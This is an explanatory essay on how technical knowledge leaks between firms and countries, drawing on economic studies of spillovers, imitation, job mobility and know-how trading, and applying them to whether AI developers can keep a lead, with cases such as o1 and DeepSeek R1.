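# How technical knowledge leaks between firms and countries, and whether a lead in AI can be kept

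## What is innovation information, and what counts as a leak?

Firms and governments pay for research so they can make things others cannot yet make. What they learn rarely stays with them. Employees change jobs, competitors buy the product and take it apart, scientists publish, and sometimes somebody steals the files. Economists care about this spread because it affects who will pay for research. Governments care because it affects how long a military advantage lasts. In artificial intelligence (AI), it affects whether a company or country that takes the lead can keep it.

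Innovation information is anything that helps another party reproduce or overtake a technical advance, including machines, working files, and the bare fact that a method works. A leak is a transfer of this information that its holder did not intend, and it can be legal. Information leaks when an engineer says too much to a friend at another company, or when a competitor buys a manufacturer's product and cuts it open.

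### Why knowledge is hard to own

Technical knowledge is what economists now call non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once. Only one builder can use a given steel beam, but they can all use the same method of calculating its load. Thomas Jefferson described this property in a letter to Isaac McPherson of August 1813, comparing an idea to a flame that can light a neighbour's candle without going out. He also noticed that whoever receives an idea cannot get rid of it, which matters just as much for leaks. A court can make a thief return a machine, but it cannot make an engineer forget a recipe, even if it forbids her to use it.

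In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why knowledge is hard to sell. It is expensive and risky to produce but often costs very little to pass on. Without legal protection, the first buyer can copy and resell it, so the seller's monopoly ends with the first sale. Buyers also cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Arrow thought they might instead judge its value by what similar information had been worth in the past, which undervalues some discoveries and overvalues others.

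The owner could use the knowledge in-house instead of selling it. But Arrow noted that the discoverer may be worse at using it than someone else would be, and that any productive use reveals at least part of the secret. Staff who move between firms take more of it with them.

Legal rights help only partly, because it is hard to say where one piece of information stops and the next begins. Arrow gave the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. A patent office could perhaps charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But a second inventor who hears of the finding and tests chemically related metals is also using it, and no workable patent system could charge him for that, or charge the people who later build on his results.

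Economists call what the second inventor received a spillover, which is a benefit that one party's research gives to others who did not pay for it. A spillover doesn't require a leak, since published papers also produce them, and a leak produces no spillover if the thief cannot understand the stolen file. Arrow expected a free-enterprise economy to spend too little on research because of spillovers, especially on basic research, which is mainly useful as an input to other people's inventions. He also pointed out that once the knowledge exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free, so leakage that hurts the inventor is good for nearly everyone else.

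This argument depends heavily on the premise that knowledge is cheap to pass on. Arrow wrote that it frequently is, but some knowledge is very expensive to pass on. The cost depends on what form the knowledge takes.

### Four things that can leak

A firm that makes turbine blades might spend ten years developing an alloy that stays strong at temperatures that soften its competitors' blades.

The blade itself is a working artefact. Anyone who has one can fit it to an engine the same day without understanding it. A competitor's chemists can also measure its composition, but they will have more trouble working out the process, because the order and timing of the heating steps may leave few traces in the finished metal.

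The firm also has written knowledge, such as the specification, furnace schedule, test results and drawings. These cost almost nothing to copy, so they fit Arrow's premise best. A competitor that obtains them learns the process as well as the composition, and can begin making its own blades.

It may still fail, because the furnace crew know things that aren't in any document, such as how the melt looks when it is ready to pour and which supplier's ingots cause trouble. Such unwritten skill and judgement is called tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. It passes mainly through working together, and later studies of laboratories have confirmed that it usually spreads slowly and with the people who have it.

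A competitor may also learn that the thing is possible, or which approach worked. Suppose it learns only that blades rated for such temperatures are on sale. It now knows that the search is not hopeless, and a board that had refused to pay for the research may change its mind. Suppose it also hears which family of additives worked. If there were ten candidate families and each took a year to test, a competitor testing them in random order would need five and a half years on average to find the right one. A one-sentence rumour would cut that to one year.

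In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) drew much the same distinction between specific data, such as a blueprint, and a general idea. He argued that a well-prepared developer may need only the idea, and that sometimes a demonstration alone is enough to prompt others to try, as with the atomic bomb. He added that drawing attention to an idea can matter even when the idea is already public. The literature of any technical field contains far more proposals than anyone can test, so it helps a great deal to know which of them a leading firm has quietly adopted. Bostrom also noted that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth having.

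### The same four things in AI

Developers build modern AI models from data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power used to train and run a model. Compute is a physical resource, so it does not leak. A developer has to buy, rent or build it, which limits what anyone can do with leaked data or algorithms.

The artefact in AI is the file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Most of the rest consists of algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that let a developer get a better model from the same compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012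 and 2023. At that rate, a developer cut off from two years of improvements would need about eight times as much compute to get the same result.

An insight usually exists in several forms at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a training recipe may exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in the heads of its developers. An outsider can therefore copy the code, steal the documents or get one of the developers to talk. Some insights are small enough to pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The knowledge that something is possible leaks most easily. RAND gives the example of the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Outsiders could easily notice that such models existed and worked, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

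Weights and insights are also useful in different ways to whoever takes them. A thief who steals weights has a finished model and can use it straight away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of an insight with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's preferences among a model's answers to train it to be more helpful. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every model it trained from then on, but would still have needed the compute, data and engineers to train them.

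Distillation fits the fourfold scheme less neatly. It means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student's developer does not need to see the teacher's weights or code. Distillation most resembles buying blades on the open market and analysing them in the alloy case, except that a distiller can ask the teacher new questions and collect millions of answers.

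### Disclosure, lawful spread and theft

Information has not leaked if its holder released it on purpose. Publication gives it to everybody, and a licence gives it to a paying customer on conditions. To get a patent, an inventor publishes a description full enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention, and in return the state bars everyone else from using it for a fixed term. The US term was 17 years when the Supreme Court described this bargain in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). AI developers also disclose information on purpose, most completely when they release an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download.

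Information also spreads lawfully against the holder's wishes. A firm that prefers secrecy to a patent can rely on trade secret law, but the Court said this law does not prevent independent invention, accidental disclosure, or reverse engineering, which means working back from the finished product to the process. A patent would stop even an independent inventor. American trade secret law has changed little on this point. *Trade Secrets 2025*, a guide for legal practitioners (Weber and Lee, 2025), cites a 2024 federal appeals decision for the rule that a trade secret gives no claim against someone who discovered it independently or reverse engineered it.

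Strictly, independent invention is not a leak, because no information passes from one party to the other. But the second inventor has often heard that the first one succeeded, which is itself useful information. These cases can be very hard to tell apart from outside, which makes it difficult to measure how much of a rival's progress came from leaks.

The law does forbid theft and breach of confidence, and *Kewanee* was a dispute about breach of confidence. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that detect radiation, and at first could grow only crystals less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Several employees, all bound by confidentiality agreements, later formed or joined a competitor called Bicron, which started up in August 1969 and had a 17-inch crystal by April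 1970. The trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 techniques that Harshaw claimed as secrets, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could protect such secrets.

Whether a leak was legal matters greatly in court, but it matters less to how long a lead lasts. A competitor can learn about a new alloy by reading a journal, analysing a blade made from it or bribing the furnace foreman, and each route brings the competitor closer to the firm that invented it. The routes differ in how widely they spread the knowledge. Publication helps every competitor at once, while a thief has good reason to keep the knowledge secret.

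### Lag and catch-up time

When people say that a rival is "two years behind", they may mean its lag or its catch-up time. Lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped advancing, so it depends on how fast the follower can progress.

Put the leader at 100 on some scale of performance and the follower at 80. The 20 points between them are compatible with very different situations:

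| Situation | Leader's time from 80 to 100 (the lag) | Follower's pace | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower repeats the leader's work at the leader's pace | 24 months | 10 points a year | 24 months |
| Follower knows which approach worked | 24 months | 40 points a year | 6 months |
| Leader has recently sped up, follower has not | 6 months | 10 points a year | 24 months |

Leaks mainly speed up the follower, so they can drastically shorten catch-up time without changing the lag on the day of the leak. In August 1969, the crystal maker Bicron had grown nothing. Harshaw had last been in that position in 1949, so Bicron's lag by crystal size was 20 years. Bicron then took about eight months to match what Harshaw had achieved by 1966. Crystal size is a crude measure, though. Bicron's people had brought years of experience from Harshaw, so they were never 20 years behind in knowledge,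 and Harshaw may have improved further after 1966.

Leaders usually keep improving, so the outcome depends on both speeds. If the leader in the table keeps gaining 10 points a year and the follower gains 40, they draw level after eight months instead of six. If the follower only copies each advance a year later, its lag stays at one year, however much it copies. A one-year lag equals a gap of 10 points when the leader improves by 10 points a year and 40 points when it improves by 40, so the gap in capability can grow even while the lag in time stays constant.

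Information may also leak faster the further ahead the leader gets. Bostrom suggested this, and that a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level, but he gave no measurements for either idea. If he is right, a leader who speeds up gains little extra distance and mostly helps the follower advance.

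## How quickly do rival firms learn what an innovator knows?

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, the first systematic measurement of how fast technical information reaches an innovator's rivals. It used data from 100 American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they learned in detail what the product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

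The details of a new product or process reach rivals faster than the decision to develop it because the two delays are measured from different points. The delay for the decision starts when the firm makes it, and outsiders have little to notice then. The year for the details starts once the firm has developed the product or process, when there may already be customers, suppliers and a working factory.

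Suppose that a project takes four years from decision to launch. On Mansfield's average, competitors hear about it within 18 months, so they have at least two and a half years to respond before they can buy the product. At that point they know little more than that the project exists, and they still have to work out how to build the product.

### Knowing is not yet copying

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner had already studied the next step, copying, in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). They collected data on 48 new products from major firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries of the American Northeast. Competitors had copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what copying the other 14 would take.

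Mansfield explains the study's measures in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a later review of the field. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the day its version goes on sale. Imitation cost is everything the imitator spends in that period, including spending on research, prototypes, plant, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and inventing around any patent. The study covered only legal imitation, so it doesn't measure how much an imitator would save by stealing the technology.

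Imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average, and took about 70% as long. These savings of about a third are much smaller than one would expect if knowledge cost almost nothing to pass on, as Arrow assumed. Much of the imitator's spending is on things that information cannot replace, such as a pilot plant. Products also varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator.

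For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Mansfield reports that in many of these cases the innovator was ahead in the field and had know-how from long experience with related products. Patents do not reveal such know-how, and competitors cannot easily acquire it, at least for a while.

We can combine the leak times and the imitation times for the four-year project. A competitor that waits for the details starts about a year after launch and needs another 2.8 years (70% of four), so its version goes on sale almost four years after the original. If it starts instead when the decision leaks, 15 months into the project, it will have no finished product to study and might need the full four years, but it would still reach the market only 15 months after the innovator. On these assumptions, the early leak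 shortens the innovator's lead more than the later one, even though it reveals less, provided that the competitor can do the research itself. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different samples and we made up the length of the project.

Patents often did little to slow imitators. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented innovations in the sample within four years of their introduction. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The figure was about 30% in prescription drugs, 10% in chemicals, and 7% in electronics and machinery. Without a patent, there is little to stop competitors from copying a drug, because they can often work out its composition quickly and cheaply once it is on sale. The firms thought that patents had delayed competitors by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years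 or more for about 15%.

The firms also estimated how patents would have affected imitation of the products they had left unpatented. For two of those products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish information it had kept secret.

Firms can be slow to take up a technique even after it is widely known and available. In earlier work on coal, steel, railways and brewing, Mansfield found that more than ten years generally passed between the first commercial use of an important new technique and the point when all the major American firms in the industry had begun to use it. Many of them had presumably known about it for years but did not yet think it worth the money.

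### Measuring the spread of science by citations

Surveys depend on what managers remember and are willing to tell. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, instead measured how old scientific papers were when other papers cited them. They used about 2.4 million papers from the 110 leading American universities and 235,000 from the 200 American firms that did the most research and development, all published between 1981 and 1999.

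Adams and colleagues' main measure is the modal lag, the age at which a paper is most likely to be cited. When firms cited papers by other firms, the modal lag averaged 3.3 years. The researchers then applied the same method to 356,000 patents granted to the same firms between 1975 and 1999, and found a lag of 4.8 years. They concluded that industrial science spreads about 50% faster than industrial technology.

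To see what a modal lag means, it helps to look at the formula. Leaving out some adjustments for field, industry and year, the chance that a new paper cites one published L years earlier is

p(L) = A × e^(−bL) × (1 − e^(−cL))

Here A sets the general level of citation. The last factor rises with time as more people hear of the paper, while e^(−bL) falls as the paper goes out of date. In the data c is tiny, so the last factor is almost exactly cL, and the chance of a citation is proportional to L × e^(−bL), which peaks at L = 1/b. For citations between universities in chemistry, b is 0.351, so the peak comes at 2.85 years.

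The modal lag depends on b, the rate at which papers go out of date, and not on c, the speed at which news spreads. A field that abandons old results quickly will therefore have a short modal lag whether or not anyone hears of new results sooner. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the link between short lags and fast decay, but it makes "speed of diffusion" a loose name for what they measured.

Slow journals also lengthen the lag. Among universities, the lag was 1.75 years in physics and 4.25 years in computer science, partly because computer science papers took so long to get through review. The fields differed much less when researchers cited work from their own university, which they can hear about before it appears in print.

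The firms' citations to their own work are a useful check. A firm doesn't need a leak to learn of its own results, yet the modal lag for these citations was 1.7 years for papers and almost 3 years for patents. That time seems to be spent doing the next piece of work and publishing or patenting it. If we subtract it, other firms were about 1.6 years slower than the originating firm in science and 1.8 years slower in technology, so most of the difference between science and technology disappears. The subtraction is crude, because firms also cite themselves for reasons unrelated to learning of the results earlier, but it suggests that we should not rely heavily on the 50% figure.

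Adams and colleagues offer several explanations. Scientists get credit for publishing first, so they may spread their results faster than patent holders do. Technology may also draw on older information, or the patent office may be slow. Patents took about two years on average to go from application to grant. Adams and colleagues cite a study of energy patents that dated each citing patent by its application rather than its grant, and found that the most common lag was only 2.8 years.

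### Why one year and 3.3 years do not conflict

Mansfield found that rival firms knew the details of an innovation in about a year. Adams and colleagues measured something different, the time it takes for citations to peak, which was three to five years.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, decisions | The firm decides to develop something | Rivals know of the decision | 12 to 18 months |
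| Mansfield, details | The firm has developed it | Rivals know what it is and how it works | About 1 year |
| Adams and colleagues, papers | A firm publishes a paper | Citations by other firms' papers peak | 3.3 years |
| Adams and colleagues, patents | A firm's patent is granted | Citations by other firms' patents peak, by grant date | 4.8 years |

The citation lag begins when an innovator chooses to publish a paper, so its contents are no longer secret. It ends only when someone else has read the paper, done new research and published work that cites it. A competitor could know everything in the paper on the day it appeared and still not cite it for three years.

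Mansfield's survey is much more relevant than the citation lags to how long a firm can keep something to itself. The lags more closely reflect how long known results take to lead to further results.

Patent citations have another weakness. Examiners and attorneys often suggest them, as Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2004) pointed out in an earlier draft of the same study, so a citation does not show that the inventor knew of the older patent. Referees may also suggest references for a scientific paper, but the author has to agree to include them.

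### What firms rely on instead

Why do firms pay for research if details leak within a year and patents often delay competitors by only months? Mansfield answered that innovators mostly expect to make money even if imitators appear after a few years. Surveys of how firms protect their innovations broadly support him.

In the early 1980s Richard Levin, Alvin Klevorick, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter surveyed about 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, and published the results in 1987. The managers rated lead time, the advantage of being first, above patents as protection for both products and processes. They rated secrecy above patents for processes but below patents for products, probably because competitors can buy a product and take it apart but usually can't see how it is made.

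*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reported a similar 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. In most industries, firms relied most on secrecy and lead time and least on patents. Secrecy had become much more important for protecting products since the earlier survey, and larger firms may also have relied somewhat more on patents.

Firms nevertheless take out many patents. In another survey of 100 firms that Mansfield describes, car makers said that patents had not been essential to any invention they developed or introduced between 1981 and 1983, yet they patented about 60% of their patentable inventions. According to Cohen and colleagues, firms patent not only to prevent copying but also to stop rivals from patenting related inventions, to have something to bargain with, and to avoid being sued. Chemical firms commonly use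 patents to block substitutes, while makers of telecommunications equipment and semiconductors are more likely to use them to force rivals to negotiate. So the number of patents in an industry is a poor guide to how well patents keep imitators out.

The high ranking of secrecy is harder to reconcile with Mansfield's one-year leak. Perhaps firms got better at keeping secrets between the two studies, or perhaps managers overrate secrecy. But even a temporary secret can be worth keeping. If a competitor needs almost three years to copy a product once it has the details, hiding them for one more year gives the innovator another year alone on the market. Secrecy then protects the firm in much the same way as lead time, and the firm has to keep producing new secrets as the old ones get out.

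### The limits of surveys and citations

A manager has to guess what a competitor knows from what she can see, such as the launch of a similar product or the hiring of one of her engineers. If a competitor stole a file and used it quietly, she would have nothing to report, so the surveys probably miss some of the fastest leaks. She may also blame a leak for a project that the competitor thought of by itself.

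An average is also a poor guide to how long a lead lasts, because a firm loses its lead when its fastest rival catches up, even if the others are far behind. And "the detailed nature and operation" of a process might mean a complete furnace schedule to one manager and a rough description to another. The imitation study suggests that this difference matters, since some imitators who could examine the product still spent as much as its inventor.

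Citation data leave out tacit knowledge and whatever firms never publish. Adams and colleagues found that firms cited one another only about three months more slowly than universities did, and took this as a sign that firms do not delay publication much. They acknowledged that the inference fails if firms block some papers permanently, because those papers, the most important ones for studying secrecy, would never enter the data.

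None of these studies measured how fast the rivals would have moved without leaks, and all of them cover manufacturing firms from the 1970s to the 1990s. Gaps between AI developers are usually measured by how well their models perform, which is different from what their engineers know. Working out how much of a rival's progress came from leaks would take evidence from the rival about what it learned, when and from whom. Studies that track engineers as they change jobs, or that use surveys or interviews to find out what they tell friends at other companies, come closer to providing that evidence.

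## How does knowledge leave a firm when nobody steals it?

An engineer who changes jobs takes her tacit knowledge with her, even if she leaves every document behind. She can legally use her general skills but not her old employer's secrets, though she may find it hard to tell the two apart.

If knowledge travels with people, it should spread first among nearby firms, because most people change jobs without moving house. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) tested this with patent citations. Firms in the same field tend to cluster, which would produce some local citations anyway, so they matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the earlier patent. When they excluded firms' citations to their own patents, the citing patents were roughly two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan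 area as the cited patent. This local advantage faded very slowly over time.

The result depends on what counts as the same field. When Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean chose controls from narrower technology classes in 2005, the local effect within the United States disappeared. Jaffe and colleagues defended their method, and the size of the effect is still disputed.

Local citations do not show that job moves carry the knowledge, because people at neighbouring firms also meet socially. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, tested this more directly by following the holders of major semiconductor patents from firm to firm. Citations to important chip patents clustered locally only in certain regions, above all in Silicon Valley, and engineers' moves between firms helped explain where. If being close were enough, every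 chip-making region should have shown the same pattern. But regions where engineers move often may differ in other ways too, so stronger evidence would come from a case where something outside the industry changed how often they moved.

### Do non-compete agreements keep knowledge in?

Employers can try to stop such moves with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for a set time after leaving. A promise to keep secrets is hard to enforce, because the old employer rarely sees what its former engineer does at the new firm, but it can find out where she works much more easily.

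California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since the nineteenth century, while Massachusetts long enforced them. Gilson (1999) argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* that this difference helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Californian engineers could move freely to competitors and start-ups, taking their knowledge with them. Each firm lost some secrets but could also hire people who knew its competitors' secrets. AnnaLee Saxenian had earlier attributed the engineers' movement to the region's business culture. Gilson thought the law came first, and that California had adopted it by historical accident.

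Two regions are too few to settle the question. The Californian rule was also about a century old when Silicon Valley took off, so it cannot by itself explain the timing. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers in California changed employers within their region more often than computer workers elsewhere, but they warned that local culture might be the reason.

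Michigan offers a better test because the state of its labour market did not prompt the change in its law on non-competes. Michigan had banned these agreements since 1905, but in March 1985 a general reform of its antitrust law repealed the ban, apparently because nobody noticed it was there. Employers could suddenly enforce non-competes. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis do not mention them as a reason for the reform, and a labour lawyer who practised there at the time recalled that the change came "out of the blue".

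In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, a working draft, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan, or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes, before Michigan began enforcing them. They counted a job move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company, and compared how mobility changed in Michigan and in the other states to account for national trends. The rate at which Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed employers fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. It fell further for inventors who specialised in a narrow technology and for those whose work built mostly on their own firm's patents.

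The 19.8% comes from the draft and may differ from the final estimate. The published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), confirms the direction of all three effects. The fall is only relative, because job moves in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s while they kept rising elsewhere. The method also misses anyone who doesn't patent. Jagadeesh Sivadasan and his co-authors instead compared high-tech workers in states that enforce non-competes strongly with those in states that do not. According to the University of Michigan's *Locked in*, they also found that workers stayed longer in their jobs where enforcement was strong, and earned less.

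Some of the people whom non-competes kept from joining local rivals moved to other states instead. *Regional disadvantage* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that the Michigan change pushed inventors towards states that did not enforce the agreements, especially inventors whose work was more influential. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that Michigan's technical staff also became more likely to switch industries, and earned less when they did, which suggests that they could use less of what they knew. So non-competes may protect an employer's secrets from local rivals while the state loses some of its workers' skill.

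Barnett and Sichelman (2020) disputed this whole line of argument. They argued that non-compete law cannot explain why Silicon Valley and Boston diverged, and that the widely cited studies fail to show that non-competes reduce either job moves or innovation. In an opinion piece for The Hill, they wrote that economists, including in the Michigan study, had over-simplified state law or got it wrong. That study depends on how freely employers could enforce non-competes before 1985 and how strictly courts applied them afterwards. One Michigan lawyer told Marx and colleagues that judges enforced them readily at first and then "got sick of noncompetes".

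Even if the Michigan estimate is right, it measures how often people moved, not what knowledge they brought with them. It gives good reason to think that non-competes keep some engineers from joining rivals. Gilson's larger claim, that a region grows faster without non-competes, has much weaker support. Michigan's history could support either side, since its car industry boomed around the time of the 1905 ban, but the ban stayed in force for decades after the boom ended.

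### Why engineers help their competitors

Engineers can also pass on what they know without changing jobs. In the 1980s Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces and roll it into bars and other shapes. His sample was the four largest producers and six others chosen at random. All ten said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. He reported the results in a 1987 article and in a book chapter, von Hippel (1988), *Cooperation Between Rivals*.

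A trade of know-how usually starts when an engineer with a problem telephones an engineer at another firm whom she met at a conference. He decides whether the answer is vital to his own firm. If it isn't, and she seems knowledgeable enough to be useful one day, he helps her, and she owes him a favour. Nobody records these favours, but managers know what their firms get in return. The firm Chaparral let competitors into its plant only if they let Chaparral into theirs.

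Von Hippel used a simple model to explain why this kind of trading pays. Two firms each have one improvement that the other lacks. An improvement is worth R to a firm when both firms have it, and R + ΔR when only that firm has it. Trading leaves each firm with two shared improvements, worth 2R, instead of one exclusive improvement, worth R + ΔR, so both firms gain whenever R is greater than ΔR. The table gives one firm's payoff when R is 10.

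| What happens | Payoff if ΔR is 4 | Payoff if ΔR is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms share | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | 14 | 25 |
| This firm takes and gives nothing | 24 | 35 |
| This firm gives and gets nothing | 10 | 10 |

In a single exchange, a firm always gains by taking the answer and giving nothing back. But engineers expect to need help again, and people soon stop helping someone who never returns a favour. When exchanges are repeated, the firms in the middle column do best if they keep sharing, while those in the right-hand column do best if they don't share.

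Von Hippel thought that most know-how belongs in the middle column, because any competent firm could work it out with some time and money. Aerospace engineers told him that they shared freely in normal times but stopped when a large government contract was coming up. A competitor would then have no time to find the answer independently, so exclusive knowledge was temporarily worth much more. The engineers started sharing again after the award.

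Individual engineers can misjudge the value of what they give away. For several years, one minimill was the only one that could roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. It lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

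Not all firms trade know-how. Von Hippel added an eleventh firm, Quanex, to his steel study because others had told him that it behaved differently. Quanex made specialty steels, allowed no plant visits and did not trade, and it said that secrecy was normal among specialty producers. His early interviews in other industries suggested that trading was common among aerospace firms and makers of waferboard, a wood panel, but rare or absent among fabricators of powdered metals. These samples were small, and the steel study relied only on the firms' own accounts of what they shared.

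Von Hippel suggested that some of the rapid spread Mansfield had measured might be know-how that firms traded for something of similar value. The minimills' managers knew about the trading and approved of it, so strictly it was not a leak. In some other industries, engineers traded know-how more or less without management's knowledge. Either way, a firm's lead over its trading partners shrinks, while firms with nothing to offer stay behind.

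### Products, suppliers and customers

A competitor can learn about a product without anyone's help by buying it and taking it apart. In the 1980s, Levin and colleagues surveyed research managers, who rated this second only to doing their own research as a way to learn about a competitor's new product. They thought it less useful for learning about a process.

The first copies of IBM's personal computer show how knowledge can leave a firm without theft. IBM launched the machine in August 1981 and built it mostly from parts that anyone could buy. The main obstacle for a competitor was IBM's copyright on the BIOS, a built-in program that links the operating system to the hardware. At Compaq, one group of engineers studied IBM's program and described what it did. A second group, who had never seen the code, then wrote a new program that met the description. Compaq announced its compatible computer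 in November 1982, 15 months after IBM's launch.

Visitors to a plant can see its production process. Minimill managers told von Hippel that equipment suppliers, who visited to sell, repair and advise, were expert at spotting modifications and quickly spread the news around the industry. Customers asked for tours to check quality and might notice changes as well. A firm can keep competitors out, but it has to let someone in to repair its equipment. It may also share know-how with a distant firm that poses no threat, and that firm may pass it on to a competitor.

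### Papers, patents and talks

Firms also publish useful results. The economic historian Robert Allen studied iron producers in England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875, when taller furnaces and hotter air blasts were saving fuel. Some firms that built record-breaking furnaces described the furnaces' design and performance in print and at meetings of professional societies, where any competitor could learn from them. Allen called this collective invention and found it puzzling, because faster progress across the industry would lower prices and hurt the firm that had given away its data.

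Von Hippel suspected that the ironmasters were really trading knowledge. They may have published results that were no longer worth keeping secret and saved newer ones for people who could offer something in return. We can't tell from the written record, because it contains only what they chose to publish.

Something similar happened in AI with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. DeepMind published them in 2022, but Buck Shlegeris (2026) writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew of them. If so, the paper mainly helped developers outside the leading companies, and its publication date is a poor guide to when DeepMind's closest rivals learned the result.

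### Job moves and gossip between AI companies

Leading AI researchers change employers often, and many of them work in California, where non-competes do little to stop them. Axios described several moves in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. In 2025 Meta hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. In 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI. Several researchers whom Meta had recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI.

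These moves gave people many chances to pass on knowledge, but they do not show what, if anything, was passed on. A researcher may be valuable to a new employer mostly for the work she will do next. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing over how OpenAI recruited, but most job changes do not lead to a lawsuit that would make evidence public.

Researchers also share information in conversation. Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that people at AI companies occasionally tell him things that seem to be important proprietary secrets, and that he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. Under von Hippel's model, an AI company should not approve of its staff trading a major training method, because exclusive use of it would be too valuable to give up. An engineer who reveals one is probably serving her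 own interests or making a mistake.

In May 2026 Shlegeris tried to estimate how much an outsider misses. He guessed that a job at a leading AI company, with its access to private information, would be as useful to him as learning everything he would otherwise find out later, including rumours, 2.5 months early.

This is one author's estimate, based on his judgement of what insiders know about safety work, model capabilities and training methods, and on informal conversations with company staff, whose median view was similar. He said he was not very sure of it and would like someone to do a proper survey. He argued that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them, and that open-weight models reveal much about how developers train them. But he gave examples of longer secrets. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it,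 and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months.

A competing developer would probably arrive at a different number. Shlegeris asked what would help him make AI safer, and he ranked algorithms and architecture as the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose. A competitor would care about them much more. Shlegeris is also unusually well connected, so a developer with fewer friends in the industry would learn more from inside access, but a strong competitor may already have found many of the same methods through its own research. The estimate also applies only to the present, because Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow if one company pulls so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models.

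### When rivals learn that an approach worked

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train o1 to reason through problems before answering. It also showed that results improved both with more of this training and with more time to reason. OpenAI did not publish the training method and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

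Competitors therefore learned which approach to pursue and that it would produce results, but they still had to work out how to do it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI. Alibaba followed a week later and Google in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its finished model, R1, with a paper explaining how the model was trained. Anthropic released a model with an extended reasoning mode in February.

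DeepSeek's paper gave later developers far more specific guidance than OpenAI's announcement had. The method that worked was fairly simple and relied mostly on rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek also reported trying two more elaborate methods without success. One scored each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through many possible lines of reasoning, much as a chess program searches through moves. Anyone who read the paper could skip those experiments.

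Ten weeks is very little time to start and finish such a project. OpenAI had worked on its approach since at least November 2023, when news of a project called Q* got out. If DeepSeek had needed 70% as long as OpenAI, the average for imitators in Mansfield's sample, it would have taken about seven months. DeepSeek had probably begun before those ten weeks. In a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. The Q* rumours may have encouraged DeepSeek and other companies, or the companies may have been working towards the same idea independently. Shlegeris had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the approach.

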